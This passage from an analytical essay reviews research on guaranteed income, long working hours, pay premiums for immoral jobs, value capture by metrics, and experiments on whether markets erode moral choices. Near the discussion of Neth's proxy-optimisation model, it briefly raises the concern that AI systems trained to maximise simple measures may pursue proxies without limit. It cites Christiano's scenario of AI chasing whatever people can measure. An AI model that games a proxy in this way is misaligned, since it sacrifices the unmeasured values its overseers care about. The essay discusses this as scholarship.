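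The largest recent American test of cash payments comes from the research organisation OpenResearch. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on 1,000 people with low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years to use as they liked, and a control group of 2,000 who received $50 a month. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the larger payment.

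Excluding the payments, people who received the larger payment had incomes about $2,000 a year lower than the control group's. Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), a blog post that reprints the first version of the abstract, gives a gap of $1,500 and a fall of 2 percentage points in the share of people in the labour market. The researchers have since revised their estimates. They also found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although they had asked detailed questions about it.

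As far as Vivalt and colleagues could tell, recipients did not replace paid work with other productive activities either. They found no significant effect on the number of degrees completed, though the estimates were generally larger for younger participants. Recipients reported higher well-being than the control group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

This counts against the idea that many low-paid workers would move to work they believe in if they had a little more money, but it does not fully test it. According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, 42 percent of the participants had no job, 57 percent were parents and 32 percent had a disability. For people in these situations, the money reduces how much they need to earn but does not add a better job to those they can get. Participants also knew that the payments would stop after three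 years, while the effects of giving up a secure job for a more worthwhile one would last longer. Finally, a job's hours, safety or flexibility can improve without any change in its purpose, and recipients could also have moved to jobs that were no better except that they approved of the work more.

Other American trials do not show a general fall in employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots in the United States?*, a 2026 American Enterprise Institute review, covers 30 randomised trials with results on employment. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. Only four of those trials gave money to 500 people or more, so the OpenResearch result deserves more weight than one trial in 30 normally would. Many people could also have changed jobs without affecting this average.

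### Why firms may not offer the hours their staff want

Even if the seller can change jobs, the job she wants may not exist, although many people would take it and many firms could offer it. Working hours are the best-studied example. A lawyer may approve of her clients' cases but not endorse spending every evening and weekend on them.

In the economist George Akerlof's 1976 model of the rat race, managers on an assembly line cannot see how able each worker is, but they can see who tolerates a faster pace. Able workers accept a faster pace than they would like so that managers will not group them with slower workers and pay them less.

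Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, applied the idea to large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so a partner who works little is paid partly from what the others earn. Partners therefore want to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are inclined to work very hard. They cannot observe that inclination directly, so they rely on signs of it, especially the hours an associate bills to clients.

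An invented example shows why this leads to hours that nobody wants. Suppose a partnership is worth $200,000 to any associate. Most associates would like to work 45 hours a week, and each weekly hour beyond that, kept up until promotion, is as bad for them as losing $10,000. A keen minority are happy to work 55 hours, and each weekly hour beyond that is as bad for them as losing $5,000.

If the firm asks for 55 hours a week, the less keen associates will work ten hours more than they want. That costs them $100,000, but the prize is worth twice as much, and they can cut back once they are partners. Only a requirement of more than 65 hours will deter them. Keen associates will still compete at 66 hours, because the 11 hours beyond what they would like cost them $55,000. The partners would ask them for fewer hours if everyone could see who was keen.

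A single firm cannot easily shorten its hours alone. If it advertised a 50-hour week on the way to partnership, it would attract people who plan to work less after promotion, and its other partners would have to make up for them. This would happen even if all the firm's current associates wanted shorter hours. Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that an offer attracts the people whom the one making it least wants.

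Landers and colleagues found evidence for this account in data from two large law firms, and concluded that associates there worked too many hours. Two firms are a small sample, and long hours can have other causes, such as clients who expect an answer overnight. But law students' survey answers fit the model well. A Better Balance (2016), an advocacy group for working families, reports that eight in ten students in a survey would accept lower earnings for shorter and more flexible hours. Women in the survey worried about whether firms had suitable policies and how using them would affect their careers. Under the model, they have reason to worry, because partners would take a request for shorter hours as a sign that a lawyer is less willing to work hard.

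Moving to another firm does not help much, since other firms have the same reason to demand long hours. Associates are in a collective trap like the loan sellers', but theirs is harder to end by agreement, because a profession-wide limit on hours would take away the partners' main way of telling keen associates from the rest. Keen associates would have their evenings free, but they would later share their income with some partners who work less.

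### Who takes the job when someone refuses

A loan seller can stop serving a goal she rejects when a better job turns up. Her firm can then hire somebody else, so her departure may barely change the number of loans sold.

Suppose 100 workers can all get an acceptable job at the same basic wage, but differ in how much extra pay they would need to take an objectionable one. These amounts are spread evenly from $0 to $50,000, about $500 apart. An employer with 20 objectionable posts would need to offer a premium of about $10,000 to attract the 20 workers who mind least.

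If one of the 20 workers changes their mind about the work and leaves permanently, the employer can keep all 20 posts filled by hiring the next worker in line, whose distaste is $10,500. The premium rises by $500, and if the employer pays everyone in these posts the same, the annual wage bill rises by $10,000.

Now suppose a public campaign doubles everyone's distaste for the trade, so that it ranges from $0 to $100,000. The same 20 people still mind the work least, and the employer fills the posts by paying a premium of $20,000. The number of loans stays the same, so an observer who counted only loans would not notice that the workforce's distaste had doubled.

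Refusal reduces the amount of objectionable work only if the employer responds to the higher cost by cutting posts. Suppose it cuts one post for every $1,000 that the premium rises above $10,000. If workers' distaste for the work doubles, the market settles at 15 posts and a premium of $15,000. If distaste stays at its original levels and a single worker refuses, the expected loss is about a third of a post. Her refusal therefore reduces objectionable work, but by much less than the one post she turns down.

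A worker's refusal raises the premium an employer must pay by more when few people can do the work. If only 25 workers were qualified and their objections were spread over the same range, each would need $2,000 more than the one before to take the job. The employer would need to offer a premium of $40,000 to fill 20 posts, and one refusal would add $2,000 to it. A specialist who walks out therefore puts more pressure on her employer than a call-centre worker does.

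The same arithmetic shows what a wider choice of jobs can achieve. If ten of the 100 workers, spread evenly across the range of distaste, have debts like the seller's, they take the objectionable job because the acceptable one does not pay enough. The employer then needs only ten more people and can get them with a premium of about $5,600, which also covers the debtors' $5,000 shortfall. About eight of the ten debtors have a distaste above $10,000, so they are doing work they would refuse at the premium a free market would set.

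If somebody pays off the debts, those eight leave. The premium goes back up to $10,000, and people who mind the work less take their places. Far fewer people now do work they strongly object to, but the employer still fills 20 posts and sells as many loans as before. Better options can bring what individuals do much closer to what they endorse without changing what the economy as a whole produces.

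### Wages and sorting in immoral work

This argument implies that work people consider immoral should pay more and attract those who mind it least. Schneider and colleagues tested both predictions with Swiss wage data, two laboratory experiments and a survey.

They asked people to rate how moral or immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with hourly pay between 2010 and 2016. They drew up one list of industries themselves, without looking at wages. To guard against bias, they then had a second list drawn up by research assistants who did not know the study's purpose. The supposedly immoral industries on both lists included weapons manufacture, tobacco wholesaling and lending, which is the loan seller's trade.

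Industries rated more immoral paid more. On the researchers' own list, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived immorality (a typical difference between industries) went with 14.8 percent higher pay. On the assistants' list, the figure was 7.4 percent when students did the rating and 9.1 percent when a broadly representative sample of Swiss residents did. These figures are adjusted for workers' age, experience, managerial duties and other factors. The industries may still differ in ways the data do not capture. Lenders, for instance, might pay well because the work is stressful. Schneider and colleagues accept that the wage data alone cannot establish the cause.

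So they also created small labour markets in which only the morality of the job varied. In the first experiment, 240 people in Zurich competed for work in groups of six, over 15 rounds. Each person stated a wage, and computer-simulated firms hired those who asked for the least. Workers wrote a recommendation to a client choosing among ten options. Nine of the options each earned the client money and paid for a child's malaria treatment through UNICEF, while the tenth earned the client nothing and took away a treatment. In the neutral markets, workers recommended one of the nine good options. In the immoral markets, they had to recommend the bad one and say that it would save the most children.

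Beforehand, every participant had played a game in which they could earn more by lying about a die roll, though lying could reduce the donation to UNICEF. About a quarter lied for gain. In the immoral markets, these people offered to work 91 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the more scrupulous participants, more than a fifth of whom never offered to work. In the neutral markets, almost everyone always offered to work.

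Refusals pushed up the wage for the immoral job. It paid about 2.60 Swiss francs more on average than the neutral job, which paid close to 2.90 francs (a franc is worth roughly a dollar). The gap grew over the 15 rounds, even though people who refused could see others earning well. Refusal also reduced the number of jobs done per round, from around six in the neutral markets to fewer than four in the immoral ones. That reduction depends on how the researchers programmed the firms, which hired fewer people when wages rose, so we can't use it to predict how many posts a real lender or tobacco company would cut.

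In the second experiment, with 354 participants, Schneider and colleagues fixed the number of jobs at four per round. If people asked for too much, computer workers took the jobs instead, which capped the wage much as AI workers might in a real market. Participants therefore could not reduce the amount of immoral work by refusing it. The job this time was to pass on a false statement that played down child deaths from gun violence, and to move money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which most participants disapproved of.

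A worker could also pay 0.20 francs to move a smaller sum. The computer workers never did this, so anyone who cared only about the outcome had a reason to seek the job and do less harm than whoever would otherwise have it.

The scrupulous participants mostly did not reason that way. They offered to work 79 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the others, and when they did, they asked for 1.98 francs on average, compared with 1.13. The immoral job paid about half a franc more than either a neutral job or a matching job that helped the gun safety charity. One participant gave up the experiment's earnings and left the room, despite knowing that this would not change the donations.

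Schneider and colleagues conclude that people mainly want to avoid being involved in immoral work themselves. A high wage premium therefore shows that many workers do not want to take part in an activity, but they may still do nothing to stop it. Markets may weaken people's scruples by letting them think that someone else will do the work anyway, but many people in this study kept their scruples even when that was plainly true.

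There is less evidence on how people sort into jobs outside the laboratory. Before the first experiment, participants rated how willing they would be to work for 26 well-known companies and in 20 industries. Those who later lied for gain were more willing than the rest to work for companies and in industries whose work other people considered immoral. These were stated preferences, mostly about future jobs. Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025) studied actual employment in Swedish administrative data, but did not look at morality in particular. They found that workers differ widely in which firms they prefer, that features other than pay account for much of the variation in wages, and that some workers do not end up at the firms they most prefer.

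Awkwardly, sorting gives the largest gains to the workers who mind objectionable work least. In the example with 100 workers, the 20 people in the objectionable posts receive $200,000 in premiums for about $100,000 worth of distaste. They gain because more scrupulous people stay away. The employer pays for this, and some employers do feel the cost. Schneider and colleagues note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris have told investors that their image makes recruitment difficult, and that Facebook reportedly struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the personal data of millions of its users.

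Objectionable industries may also become more harmful as scrupulous people leave them, and the second experiment offers some support for this. Scrupulous workers gave up money to do the job in a more helpful or less harmful way 40 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the others. However, workers in the immoral version of the job made this choice 17 percentage points more often than workers in the charitable version, which the researchers had not expected. Higher wages may have made it easier to afford, or people may have wanted to make up for having taken the job. For a scrupulous person deciding whether to refuse such a job, the comparison with her likely replacement still matters most. When the number of posts is fixed, the job she refuses usually goes to someone less likely to limit the damage.

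## How measures replace purposes, and how members adopt them

A wider choice of jobs does little for a worker who has come to want whatever her employer measures. This usually happens gradually. Managers need a figure they can compare across departments, so they choose a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure. They reward people who raise it, and after a while those people may start to reason in its terms. That is a bigger change than chasing a number for a bonus, because someone who wants only the bonus still has her old values and may act on them again when the pay scheme changes.

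### Why institutions need figures that travel

People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was the area that an average family needed to live on, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor ground. A king who wanted to give his soldiers equal livelihoods would have done better to allot land in hides than in acres. But only people who knew the district could say how big a hide was, while a clerk in a distant capital could add up acres. Nguyen takes the example from the historian Theodore Porter, who argues that centralised government inevitably favours measures like the acre, which people elsewhere can use because they leave out local detail.

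Grades work the same way. A teacher can tell a nursing student how an essay relates to her future work, and tell a future journalist to write more clearly. An admissions officer cannot sort thousands of such comments, but she can sort grade averages in seconds and reject everyone below a cut-off. According to Jack Schneider and Ethan Hutt, whose history of American grading Nguyen cites, schools standardised grades to make them easier for administrators and employers to use.

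Measures can replace an institution's purposes without anyone intending harm, even when its own members choose the measures. Nguyen gives a slightly fictionalised account of humanities departments at his university that joined forces against budget cuts. They agreed to push for 5 percent more faculty posts and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of colour. Nguyen also wanted new staff to do creative work and have varied intellectual interests, but a changing group of representatives could not have tracked those qualities over the years. He calls this value swamping, to distinguish it from cases where outsiders supply the measure. The example suggests that letting staff choose their own targets would only partly solve the problem.

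### How a means becomes an end

In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), the sociologist Robert Merton described the next stage, in which some groups turn activities that began as means into ends in themselves. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), he called this the displacement of goals and explained how bureaucracies encourage it.

A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave predictably, so it teaches them to be devoted to its rules. It also tends to teach more devotion than the work needs, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than the expected load. Officials then transfer their loyalty from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves. In a case the rule-makers did not foresee, officials apply the rules anyway and defeat their purpose.

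Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship with an American expedition.

Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension encourage officials to be cautious, but Merton did not think self-interest explained everything. Officials also take pride in their routines and resent outsiders who try to change them. He gave examples but did not measure anyone's attitudes over time, so his account describes the mechanism better than it shows how common it is.

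Merton was writing about rules. Numerical targets may be harder to keep subordinate to their purpose, because a sales team can always try to raise a figure, whereas an official can obey a rule completely and then turn to something else.

### How pay for one task draws effort from another

People can also neglect a purpose without any change in their loyalties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them well. The worker divides her effort among the tasks, at a personal cost *C*. The employer sees only imperfect signals of what she did, and pays her a fixed sum *β* plus a rate *α* for each unit of measured performance. With *m* as her expected measured performance, the arrangement is worth

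*αm* + *β* − *C* − ½*rV*

to her, where *V* is the variance of her pay and *r* is how much she dislikes risk.

In the case that Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study, *C* depends only on her total effort, so she does not mind which task she does. Higher pay for one task then draws her attention away from the others.

Suppose a teacher has 32 hours a week to divide between skills that appear in a standardised test and discussion that makes pupils curious. Each activity is worth 10 × √*h* points to the pupils, where *h* is the hours she spends on it. Her wage is fixed, so she has no reason to favour either activity, and she follows the school's wishes by spending 16 hours on each. That produces 40 points of tested skill and 40 of curiosity, or 80 in total.

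The school now introduces a bonus for test results. She increases her work to 36 hours a week and spends all of it on test preparation. Tested skill rises from 40 points to 60, which looks like a 50% improvement, but curiosity falls to zero, so the total falls from 80 to 60. She would have to spend 64 hours a week on test preparation to bring the total back to 80. If the school could also measure curiosity and paid the same per point for both, she would spend 18 hours on each and produce a total of about 85.

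Real teachers usually care about their pupils, so few would drop discussion entirely. But the example shows why an employer may do better to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding a task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure. An employer can also split the job, so that one person does the measurable work and another does the rest.

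The teacher in this example serves a goal that she may not endorse, but it has not changed what she values in education. If the school abolished the bonus, she would go back to dividing her time evenly.

### What rankings did to law schools

American law schools show both kinds of change. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how the US News & World Report rankings affected these schools, and Nguyen uses their findings as his main case.

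Before the magazine began its rankings, law schools had different missions. Some focused on academic research, some on preparing students for corporate work, and others on serving disadvantaged communities nearby. Applicants read about these missions, visited schools and talked to people, which meant many had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to become.

The magazine ranked every school on a single list, giving the most weight to the grades and admission test scores of entering students and the employment rate of graduates. A school that admits local applicants with lower scores will therefore probably lose rank, however well it serves its city. Espeland and Sauder report that schools soon lost donations and applicants after falling in the rankings, and that most schools gave up their original missions to focus on their rank.

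A dean could do this while despising the rankings, because the school would suffer if she ignored them. She is in much the same position as the teacher with the bonus. Nguyen thinks the students were affected differently. Some cared about rank only because employers did, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed to care about it directly. These students assumed they should go to the best school they could get into, and that the magazine's list showed which one was best.

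This is harder to establish than the change in the schools. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions between prospective students, and the people who join them may be unusually concerned with rank. It is also hard to tell from a post whether its writer wants a high rank for its own sake or for the job it may bring. Nguyen suggests a way to distinguish the two. A student who hopes to work on immigration reform might want a well-ranked school because it would give her influence, but she would accept a lower rank for better training in activism. A student whose values have been captured by the ranking would turn down the better training to keep the higher rank.

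Nguyen also discusses the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. When the UN began to publish it, the committee responsible warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry found that governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to raise their position, although no concrete reward depended on it. They may have wanted the prestige, but the example suggests that a measure can become a goal without a bonus scheme.

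### Why clear numbers win

Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases where a measure dominates a person's reasoning. Someone who counts her steps to get healthier and checks every few months whether she feels better does not count, because she treats the number as a tool and can drop it.

Numbers have several advantages over vaguer considerations in decisions. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to believe a claim if it is easy to take in, even when the only difference is a more readable typeface. Nguyen suggests that numbers benefit from this because everyone is used to them, which is plausible, though the research did not test it directly. Numbers also relieve people of difficult choices. Someone who wonders whether she is a good parent, friend and lawyer may never reach an answer, but she can quickly check whether she billed more hours than last month.

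Numbers are at least as useful when people have to justify themselves to others. The loan seller can tell her manager that she closed forty loans, and he will understand at once. If she spent the week persuading three borrowers not to take loans that would have ruined them, she will need longer to explain why that was good work, and he may not agree. Once everybody in an office has adopted the same measure, they can easily explain their work to each other, and anyone who still cares about something else has to argue for it.

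People may not notice that this has happened to them. An academic can still say she cares about truth and understanding while judging each of her papers by its citations and the journal's rank. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the measure has changed how she applies her values but not how she describes them. A survey of her general values would find no change, so her stated approval of "research" would be weak evidence that she approves of how she now works.

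Nguyen himself is an example. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he says he entered philosophy because he loved strange questions about the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank journals and departments by status, and to move up the list he began writing technical papers that bored him. 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast summary of his 2026 book of that name, adds that nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He nearly left the profession before returning to questions that interested him.

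In *The Score*, Nguyen asks why people enjoy scores in games so much if scores do this kind of damage at work. He answers that players control the score in a game. They adopt a goal for an evening because trying to reach it is absorbing, and they can stop whenever they like, but an employee who stops caring about her performance targets may lose her job. Nguyen therefore advises people to keep some distance from the measures they cannot escape. A broadcaster might want subscribers because she needs them to reach people, but be willing to lose some for a better programme. This seems sensible for people with some security, though it would not help much at a firm that dismisses its lowest seller every month.

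### What people lose when a value does not fit

Nguyen objects to value capture, even when people consent to it, because ready-made values tend to fit them badly. He draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people find out what to value partly by trying out a goal for a while and noticing whether they feel interested or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of moving up a scale of difficulty, and it made him miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he looked for elegant climbs instead and tried to do them with as much control as possible. He could make this change because nobody else depended on his definition of good climbing.

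People who adopt an institution's measure cannot adjust it in this way. If each law school could choose what counted towards its rank, nobody could use the ranking to compare schools. A measure is therefore useful to the institution only if it ignores differences between people, but those differences determine which version of a value would suit a particular person. When someone adopts the measure unchanged, boredom or exhaustion no longer leads her to reconsider.

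The argument holds only if people learn fairly well from such experience and differ enough that a standard value suits many of them badly. Nguyen accepts that some climbers thrive on the difficulty scale and that value capture is sometimes worth its costs. He also leaves open whether value capture violates people's autonomy, a claim he tried to defend in an earlier version and then dropped. His argument gives reason to expect that many people with captured values would revise them on reflection, but it provides no estimate of how many.

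### Whether institutions change people or attract them

Law students who care mostly about prestige may have acquired that value at law school or gone there because they already had it. Merton asked the same question about officials, and cited a suggestion that bureaucracies mostly employ people who value security above all.

Comparing new students with older ones is not enough to show whether a school changes what its students value. Suppose 100 students enter a law school, and 50 of them care about prestige more than anything else. If 20 of the other 50 drop out, the share of prestige-seekers rises from 50 percent to 62.5 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers have to follow the same people over time, and ideally compare them with similar people who went elsewhere.

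The psychologist Kennon Sheldon and the law professor Lawrence Krieger followed American law students from the start of their studies. They found that during the first year the students' well-being fell and their values moved away from serving the community and towards image and appearance. Self-selection at entry cannot explain this change, because the study followed the same students over time, but they might also have changed in another demanding course, or with age. In a later study of two law schools, Sheldon and Krieger found that students who felt their teachers supported their autonomy fared better. This suggests that something in the institution contributed, though students choose their schools, and happier students may judge their teachers more kindly.

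Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler interviewed employed American men in 1964 and interviewed some of them again ten years later. Men whose work was complex and left them room for their own judgement became more intellectually flexible and more inclined to value self-direction. Flexible men also tended to move into more complex jobs. Kohn and Schooler used a statistical model to separate the two effects, so their conclusion depends on its assumptions. If they are right, closely supervised work may weaken the habit of independent judgement that people need in order to question the goals of their work.

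Neither study was about metrics, so they support the general claim that institutions change people's values more than they support Nguyen's explanation of how.

Self-selection is a less likely explanation at elite universities. Amy Binder and colleagues interviewed students and recent graduates of Harvard and Stanford, and found that many had arrived knowing little about consulting or finance. These students are unlikely to have chosen their university to enter those fields. They came to want the jobs on campus, where recruiters were highly visible and other students treated the jobs as a mark of success. But the interviewees were partly recalling what they used to want, and ambitious students might have looked for another competition at any university. Some may also have needed the salary to repay student debt.

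In surveys by Harvard's student newspaper, however, more graduating seniors are heading into consulting and finance than hope to be working there in ten years. Those who plan to leave have not fully adopted these industries' values. They may be using a prestigious job as a means to something else, as Nguyen's activist uses a prestigious law school. Researchers would need to survey the same people ten years later to find out whether they followed through on their plans.

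These studies make it likely that institutions change some people's values as well as attracting people who already share them. They do not show which effect is larger, or whether the people who changed would endorse their new values. A law student who comes to care more about her career, for example, may have good reasons for the change.

### When maximising a proxy goes wrong

Proxies often work well. People count deaths in much the same way everywhere, so a government can use mortality figures without losing much. Nguyen thinks that clear shared targets are worth having, despite their drawbacks, when millions of people have to coordinate, as in cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He sees much less reason for everyone to share one measure of fitness or of a good family life.

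A proxy can also work at first and fail later. 99% Invisible recounts Nguyen's example of police statistics in New York, where counts of arrests and closed cases exposed corruption and bias. Officers then learned to improve the figures by discouraging people from reporting crimes, or by writing speeding tickets, which open and close a case at once. Nguyen admits he got the story from the television drama *The Wire*, so it serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

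Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out when this kind of reversal must happen, building on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the true value of a state of the world depends on all *n* of its features, while the proxy depends on only some. Resources are limited, and each feature has a lowest possible level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing a proxy that counts only some features drives every uncounted feature down to its lowest level. If an uncounted feature were above that level, one could reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature, which would raise the proxy further.

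This need not be a disaster, as one of Neth's examples shows. Applied to a law school, *x* is what the school's ranking counts and *y* is its service to the local community (Neth uses happiness and beauty). The true value is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit the school to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The school does best with both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If it maximises *x* alone, it ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero.

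Suppose the school starts with *x* and *y* both at 3, a total of 6. It has some unused resources, so it can raise *x* to about 3.58 without cutting *y*, its local service, and the total rises to 6.58. After that it can raise *x* only by cutting *y*, and the total falls to 4.25. A school that starts with both at 2 also ends at 4.25, slightly above its starting total of 4.

Neth uses two conditions to describe the difference:

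- **Minimal Balance** holds if every state with the highest achievable true value keeps at least one uncounted feature above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance** holds if some uncounted feature is above its lowest level today, and every achievable state in which that feature is at its lowest level is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are now.

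Both schools meet the first condition, but only the school that starts at 3 meets the second. An institution that already does a reasonable amount of unmeasured good therefore has the most to lose from pursuing a measure. Neth prefers these conditions to the one Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed. Their condition guarantees harm only if unmeasured features can fall far enough, and it excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get.

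The model also gives a rough estimate of when better measurement is worthwhile. Maximising the proxy leaves the school about 2.4 worse off than the best outcome would, so it should be willing to give up as much as 2.4 to find out what it really values and pursue that instead.

These results concern the long run and do not show how quickly the damage comes. They also assume that one party controls every feature and pursues the proxy without limit, which few human institutions do. Neth thinks AI systems may come closer, because developers often train them by optimizing heavily for a simple measure. Paul Christiano has developed this concern into a scenario in which AI pursues whatever people can measure.

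Neth's most practical suggestion for human institutions is to pursue a proxy only until things start to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This does not require anyone to measure true value exactly, but somebody has to notice that it is falling. A dean who remembers what her school's legal clinic did for the neighbourhood can notice when the school has given up too much for its ranking, but students who learned from the ranking what a good law school is would have trouble seeing the loss.

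## How markets change what people will do and buy

A market can lead a worker to act against her own values without changing them. A loan seller might prefer to turn away a borrower who cannot repay, but approve the loan because a rival firm would make it anyway. Markets can also lead people to buy things they wish did not exist. A parent may buy her daughter a phone only because every other girl in the class has one. Researchers have mostly used artificial markets to study how people act, but have mostly studied what people buy in ordinary life, so the findings on buying are easier to apply outside the laboratory.

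### A mouse for ten euros

The best-known experiment on how markets change conduct is Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013). They offered people in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus animals that research laboratories would otherwise have gassed, and the researchers bought and looked after those that participants saved. Before choosing, participants watched a video of mice dying in the gas.

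In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46.0 percent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 to let a mouse die. In the market version, a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2 percent of the 36 sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. In a market with many traders, the share was 75.9 percent, and prices fell. Whether people decided alone or in a market made little difference when the goods had no moral significance. Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower people's moral values.

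Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called this claim unfounded and argued that the results support the opposite conclusion. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, objected that the people who decided alone did so once, while the sellers had ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each seller by the lowest price she would accept in any round, so a seller who refused to trade in nine rounds and traded in one counted as willing to let the mouse die.

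The number of rounds could matter a great deal. If someone has a one-in-ten chance of giving in during each round, the chance that she gives in at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, whether or not she is in a market.

Bartling and colleagues separated the two explanations in an experiment with students in Zurich. Participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the researchers donate 60 francs, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in pairs over how to split the 20 francs, and reaching an agreement cancelled the donation. Others decided alone which splits between themselves and a passive partner they would accept. In each setting, some people decided once and others ten times, making four groups with 404 decision-makers in total. The table gives the share in each group who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

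| | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

The rate was 41.2 percent among people who decided alone once and 74.5 percent among people who bargained ten times, which closely reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But when both groups had the same number of rounds, the market made no significant difference.

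Repetition did make a difference, even by the median price. About 40 percent of those who decided alone ten times named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to give up the donation than people who decided once. The other 57 people changed their price between rounds. At their least generous, 51 of them would have given up the donation for 10 francs or less, compared with 24 at their most generous. Bartling and colleagues suggest that behaving well in one round may make people feel entitled to behave worse in another, but ordinary indecision could produce much the same pattern.

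The Zurich study also offers some evidence on whether people approved of what they did. In a separate group, 61 of 62 people expected most others to call it inappropriate to take 20 francs instead of the donation. Yet 61.8 percent of those who made a single decision alone would have taken some amount up to 20 francs. Many of them probably knew that others would condemn the choice, and they made it outside a market. But this is evidence about a social norm, which a person can reject on reflection.

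Bartling and colleagues do not claim that markets have no effect on morals. Their market also had only two people, so either could guarantee the donation by refusing to trade. The loan seller cannot protect a borrower by refusing him a loan if another firm will give him one.

### When someone else will do it anyway

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested how people choose when their own refusal may change nothing. They put 128 people into groups of eight and assigned eight mice to each group. Each person privately chose between €10 and nothing, and if anyone in the group took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6 percent of people took the money, and every mouse died. When each person instead decided the fate of one mouse, 46.0 percent took the money.

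A person in such a group is pivotal, meaning that her choice decides the outcome, only if the other seven all refuse the money. Let *p* be the probability she gives to that, and let *c* be how bad the deaths would be for her, as a multiple of what €10 is worth to her. Taking the money gives her 1 − *c*. Refusing gives her −(1 − *p*)*c*, since the mice die anyway unless she is pivotal. Someone who cares only about consequences therefore takes the money if

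*p* × *c* ≤ 1

If the deaths would be as bad for her as losing €40, then *c* is 4, and she refuses only if she thinks her chance of being pivotal is above 25 percent. The real chance is far lower. If each of the other seven were as likely to refuse as people deciding alone, 54 percent of whom refused, the chance that all seven would refuse is 0.54⁷, or about 1.3 percent. At those odds, even a person who would give up €700 to save the mice would take the €10.

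Participants generally overestimated how likely they were to be pivotal, and those who put the chance higher were less likely to take the money (a correlation of −0.54). People might have adjusted their stated beliefs to excuse their choice. To check, the researchers asked 87 uninvolved observers to estimate the odds in a later version of the experiment. The observers' average estimate was close to the participants' own, so self-serving beliefs seem to explain little of the result.

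That later version replaced the mice with a €15 donation per person to a charity for children with cancer. Of 121 people deciding alone, 39.7 percent kept €10 for themselves. Of 120 people in groups of eight, 58.3 percent did, and every group lost its donation. When participants unexpectedly had to choose again, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but by less than one point among people deciding alone. Falk and colleagues also had 240 people choose in sequence, each seeing what earlier members of their group had done. In this version, 72.1 percent took the money, including nearly everyone who chose after the donation was lost.

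The charity version matters because the mouse results may not be fully independent of the 2013 study. Both include a comparison group of 124 people, 46.0 percent of whom took the money, so the two groups may be the same people.

The groups lost every mouse mainly because the rules required only one member to take the money. If group members had behaved as people did alone, the chance of all eight refusing would still have been under 1 percent. The share taking the money was 13 to 19 percentage points higher in groups, which is a substantial difference but much smaller than the increase in deaths. Similarly, in a lending business where any seller can make any loan, a few unscrupulous sellers could make all the bad loans even if the group setting did not change anyone else's conduct.

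It is also debatable whether the extra people who took the money did anything wrong. If the mice are going to die anyway, taking €10 harms no one. Someone who reasons this way may endorse her choice but hate the outcome. From participants' choices and stated beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimate that the death of eight mice was on average as bad for each participant as losing about €71. If that is roughly right, most group members were in a collective trap, since they would have given up far more than €10 to prevent what they jointly did. The estimate depends heavily on an assumed distribution of moral concern, so the finding that the deaths mattered more to participants than €10 is more reliable than the exact figure.

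*Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people who preferred to share responsibility with others seemed to feel this moral conflict, judging by how long they took to decide and by their remorse. They may have used the group to keep a good opinion of themselves while taking the money.

Some people do not accept the excuse. In the mouse groups, 17.9 percent of participants who were certain their own choice would not decide the outcome still refused the money. Many scrupulous workers in Schneider and colleagues' experiment demanded extra pay for immoral work even though computer workers would replace them.

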